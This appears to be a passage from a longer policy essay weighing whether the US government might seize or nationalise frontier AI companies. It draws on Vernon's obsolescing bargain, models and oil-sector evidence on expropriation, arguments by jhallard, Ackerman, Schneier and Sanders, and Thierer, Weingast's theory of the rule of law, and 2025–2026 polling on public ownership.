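In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain" between foreign companies and the countries they invest in. Before a mining company invests, it can go elsewhere, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot take the mine away, and local people gradually learn to run it. The government can then raise taxes or take over the mine.

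*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reports that this pattern fitted the seizures of natural-resource companies in the 1970s but was much weaker in manufacturing, especially in high technology. Those manufacturers had knowledge that was hard to copy, and they kept the government dependent by supplying more of it. Having allies also helped companies. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda got none because it had no allies in Chile.

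*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) models an agreement between a company and a government that no court can enforce. Each year the company invests, and the government then either takes its agreed share of the output or confiscates all of it, in which case the company never invests again. The government keeps the agreement only if its share this year, plus the discounted value of its future shares, is worth at least as much as this year's whole output. If the shares are the same every year, this is the formula above with *S* equal to one year's output and *d* equal to zero because the country cannot run the project alone.

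In this model, the company does best by investing less than the efficient amount at first and building up gradually. It also delays its payments to the government, since a government that expects a large payment next year has more to lose by confiscating now. An unusually good year increases the temptation to confiscate, so the company has to promise larger payments later. If the government cares too little about the future, investment never reaches the efficient level.

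The threat to stop investing deters a government only while it still has investment to lose. In 1963 the United States cut off aid to Sri Lanka for seizing American companies' petrol distribution facilities. Sri Lanka then nationalised almost all the remaining facilities because, according to Thomas and Worrall, it had already lost the aid. If investors abandoned the whole AI industry after one seizure, the government would have less reason to spare the next company.

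The best statistical evidence comes from oil. *High oil prices and return resource nationalism*, a VoxEU article by the economists Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin, covers 73 nationalisations of foreign-owned oil producers between 1960 and 2002. Governments were more likely to nationalise when the oil price was above its long-term trend and when leaders faced few constraints. Both results held when the economists compared each country only with itself at other times, so permanent differences between countries cannot explain them. The published version, *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011), extends the data to 2006 and reaches the same conclusion. Mahdavi (2014) also found that high prices and weak constraints on leaders made states more likely to found national oil companies.

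Governments seized oil companies even though they could have taxed the extra profits and left efficient owners in charge. The three economists argue that they did so because nobody can enforce an agreed tax rate against the government that sets it. A government keeps to the deal only because it expects future income, and when prices are very high, the oil it can take today may be worth more than that income.

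The United States has stronger courts and legislatures than most of the countries that seized oil companies, which should reassure AI investors. But comparing individual countries over time suggests that the risk of seizure rises when these constraints on government weaken, even in a country with a good record.

### How an AI company differs from an oil field

A frontier model loses most of its commercial value within months, when a better one appears. The data centres last longer, but their chips also age, and the researchers can leave. An oil field, by contrast, stays where it is and can produce for decades, and a government can hire engineers who know how to run it. AI companies are more like the high-technology manufacturers that Vernon's theory fitted badly, in that the government still needs their next product.

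Other differences make an AI company more vulnerable. Governments are less tempted to seize oil wells when the oil price falls, but AI capabilities have only gone up. Officials can also copy a model and leave its owner in business. Unlike the foreign oil companies in these studies, Larkfield has no other government to retaliate on its behalf, although its shareholders can vote in American elections.

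### Whether coercion would ruin the company

jhallard argues that a government that forced its way into a frontier lab would destroy what it wanted. No company has a reliable recipe for a leading model. Researchers work partly by intuition, and much of what they know is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down and officials cannot seize it. Many of the most important ones are already rich, care a great deal about their company's mission and can move to a competitor at will, because California does not enforce agreements that forbid it. When jhallard wrote, in early 2026, Meta had hired top researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but had not caught up with the leading American companies.

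In jhallard's imagined scenario, a court battle ends with Anthropic having to retrain Claude without some of its refusals. The staff obey, but they stop working late and take twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and managers have to reorganise several teams. Investors start to worry that the state will take the company's secrets, so it struggles to raise money for the computing power it has already ordered. The government guarantees those debts in return for seats on the board, and adds security clearances and reporting rules that slow the work further. Customers then move to better models, so the company loses revenue and the data it learns from, and the government ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind.

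This is a thought experiment, and later events support only part of it. The Pentagon threatened and blacklisted Anthropic in 2026, yet investors bought a record amount of its stock that November. But Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demands, and courts had blocked the most damaging measures. Staff who could be proud of a company that stood up for its principles might feel differently about one that had given in. In jhallard's thought experiment, the departures begin only after the company retrains its model.

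There is some evidence that researchers leave for reasons of conscience. Ackerman mentions Jacob Coxon, who announced in autumn 2026 that he had quit Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". But someone who leaves for that reason might not object to state control, and might even return to work for a government that slowed the AI race.

Even if jhallard is right about the company, a government may not need the company to stay at the frontier, because officials might want only a copy of the weights. jhallard replies that a copy would be a "depreciating asset", which competitors would overtake within a quarter. Being overtaken matters little if the army needs the model for one operation, and jhallard accepts that armed forces often prefer reliable systems to the newest ones. A secret copy would also do less damage than a takeover. If it reduced the yearly loss in the formula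 from $20 billion to $2 billion, officials with a δ of 0.9 would gain from any copy worth more than $20 billion to them.

A government might instead want to keep a model away from criminals or spies. If officials think Larkfield's next model could help someone start an epidemic, they may regard the company's private operation as a net harm, which makes *b* negative. Ruining the company would then serve their purpose, but only until someone else could build a similar model, and jhallard put the American lead over Chinese companies at about seven months. For lasting protection, officials would have to control every American developer and persuade or stop the foreign ones.

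jhallard raises the most serious objection to the argument, which is that AI companies are trying to automate their own research. A company that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce. One that needs 15 executives to oversee automated research is much easier, because a government can replace executives, investigate them or threaten them with personal liability. If officials wait until then, they may get control without driving away anyone they need. jhallard calls this "nationalization by patience" and thinks it may be the likeliest outcome in the long run.

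How soon that could happen is unclear, because the judgement of the best researchers is harder to automate than software engineering. But the protection researchers give their company will probably weaken over time, and they can do nothing about a copy that officials have already made.

The government can also pressure the researchers. Many hold work visas, and jhallard suggests that officials could renew visas faster for staff at companies that cooperate. The government could also direct chips and electricity to a willing competitor, which could use them at once. If Larkfield is one of four companies with similar models, the government has little reason to seize it, but would also lose little by ruining it.

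### The political cases for and against

Supporters and opponents of nationalisation disagree mainly about what the public gets from leaving AI companies alone. Ackerman thinks it gets almost nothing except danger. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also cites a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Outsiders cannot see into the companies, so they cannot tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors. Ackerman argues that either possibility disqualifies the owners. He wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying.

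The first part of this argument is hard to dismiss, because executives who believe their own warnings need a good reason for letting a few private companies decide how much risk everyone else takes. But this supports public control of dangerous decisions more than it supports confiscation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids and the Defense Production Act no longer authorises. Ackerman also objects to AI becoming embedded in the "Security State", and a seizure under a defence statute would probably give the models to the agencies he distrusts.

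Schneier and Sanders would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors abandoned the companies. They point out that the models are expensive to train and quickly lose their value, while competitors give away similar ones. If the companies failed, Congress could turn their research teams into national laboratories, like those that worked on nuclear power, and public bodies would run the computing as a utility, like water systems. They would not bail out the investors, and they would put the researchers on civil-service pay. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

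Under that condition, a takeover is more likely to avoid the damage jhallard describes, because the company would already be failing and researchers who disliked the new pay would have fewer places to go. Free competitors also weaken the case for the plan, since a government that can download a similar model has less need for an expensive laboratory. Schneier and Sanders could answer that a public laboratory would be open about how it trained its models and would not let advertisers influence them. Their condition had not been met by early December, when investors valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion.

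In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues against both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalisation, meaning equity stakes or profit-sharing deals. In his view, both rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competition. He argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so many companies have to try different ones and let customers choose. A government that owned part of the industry would have to decide which companies deserved support and which methods to develop. He would instead manage AI's risks through rules that apply to everyone and share its wealth through broad taxes.

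Thierer's argument is strong against a takeover meant to raise money, since a tax can do that without putting officials in charge of research. It is weaker against a takeover for security, because competition finds the products customers want, and those customers don't suffer all the harm from a stolen or dangerous model. General rules could deal with part of that problem, but like state ownership, they need officials who can judge the technology. The argument also gives a government little reason not to copy a model secretly, since that would leave competition almost unchanged.

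### Whether restraint is still a norm

Presidents may also hold back because Americans do not expect their government to keep companies. The government returned the railroads, Montgomery Ward and the steel mills to their owners, but it had seized them for a war or a labour dispute and had little use for them afterwards. By contrast, regulators still controlled Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac more than 15 years after the 2008 rescue. Fear of AI might keep a seized AI company under government control even longer, because each new model could be more dangerous than the one before.

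Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, explains that officials with the power to break limits respect them when doing so is in their own interest, as it is if citizens would act together to punish a breach. Coordinating is difficult because few people will risk opposing the government unless they expect others to join them, so officials can often mistreat one group if they keep another on their side. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, add that people need a shared and clear standard of what deserves punishment before they can coordinate.

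Suppose officials seize Larkfield and give its army contracts to a competitor. The competitor gains from the breach, so it may stay quiet even though officials could seize it next. Voters would recognise a seizure by soldiers as a breach, as they did when soldiers carried Sewell Avery out of Montgomery Ward, but they might not agree on whether a donated stake or a delayed licence is one. On Weingast's theory, gradual forms of control are therefore the hardest for citizens to stop.

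The federal stakes since 2025 have probably made that standard less clear. A Republican administration has taken shares in dozens of companies. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) describes the proposals from Trump and Senator Sanders as a sign that the politics of AI wealth have shifted. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026), which argues for nationalisation, suggests that Trump's stakes may be one reason public ownership is no longer much of a taboo. But the administration has asked companies to sign agreements even when it threatened them. If officials thought nobody would object to a seizure, they would have less reason to want a signature.

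Polls suggest that many voters would accept substantial public ownership. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults, in which 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, including 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans. Other respondents, chosen at random, saw the same proposal with Sanders's name attached. Their overall support was 64%, a difference that could be due to chance, but Republican support was only 48%. Support among Republicans may therefore depend partly on who makes the proposal.

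In an earlier poll, 62% of Americans favoured government stakes in companies that matter to national security and receive taxpayers' money, according to The Washington Times (2025). Pollsters took it on 22 August 2025, just as Trump announced the Intel deal, so it cannot show whether the deal changed people's minds. People's Policy Project commissioned a poll of Democratic voters in which far more supported than opposed public ownership and operation of AI. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that voters have become more afraid of big technology companies than of big government, though very conservative voters still fear the government more.

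People can easily support free shares when a survey mentions no costs. In July, respondents to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) chose from seven policies. The most popular, selected by 39.9%, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend. Still, a Congress that voted for Sanders's levy would have little reason to expect the public punishment that Weingast's theory depends on.

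None of these polls covered whether a president should be able to take an AI company by order, without a vote in Congress, and voters might judge a president who did so more harshly. Most Americans disapproved of the Montgomery Ward seizure, even though the country was at war.
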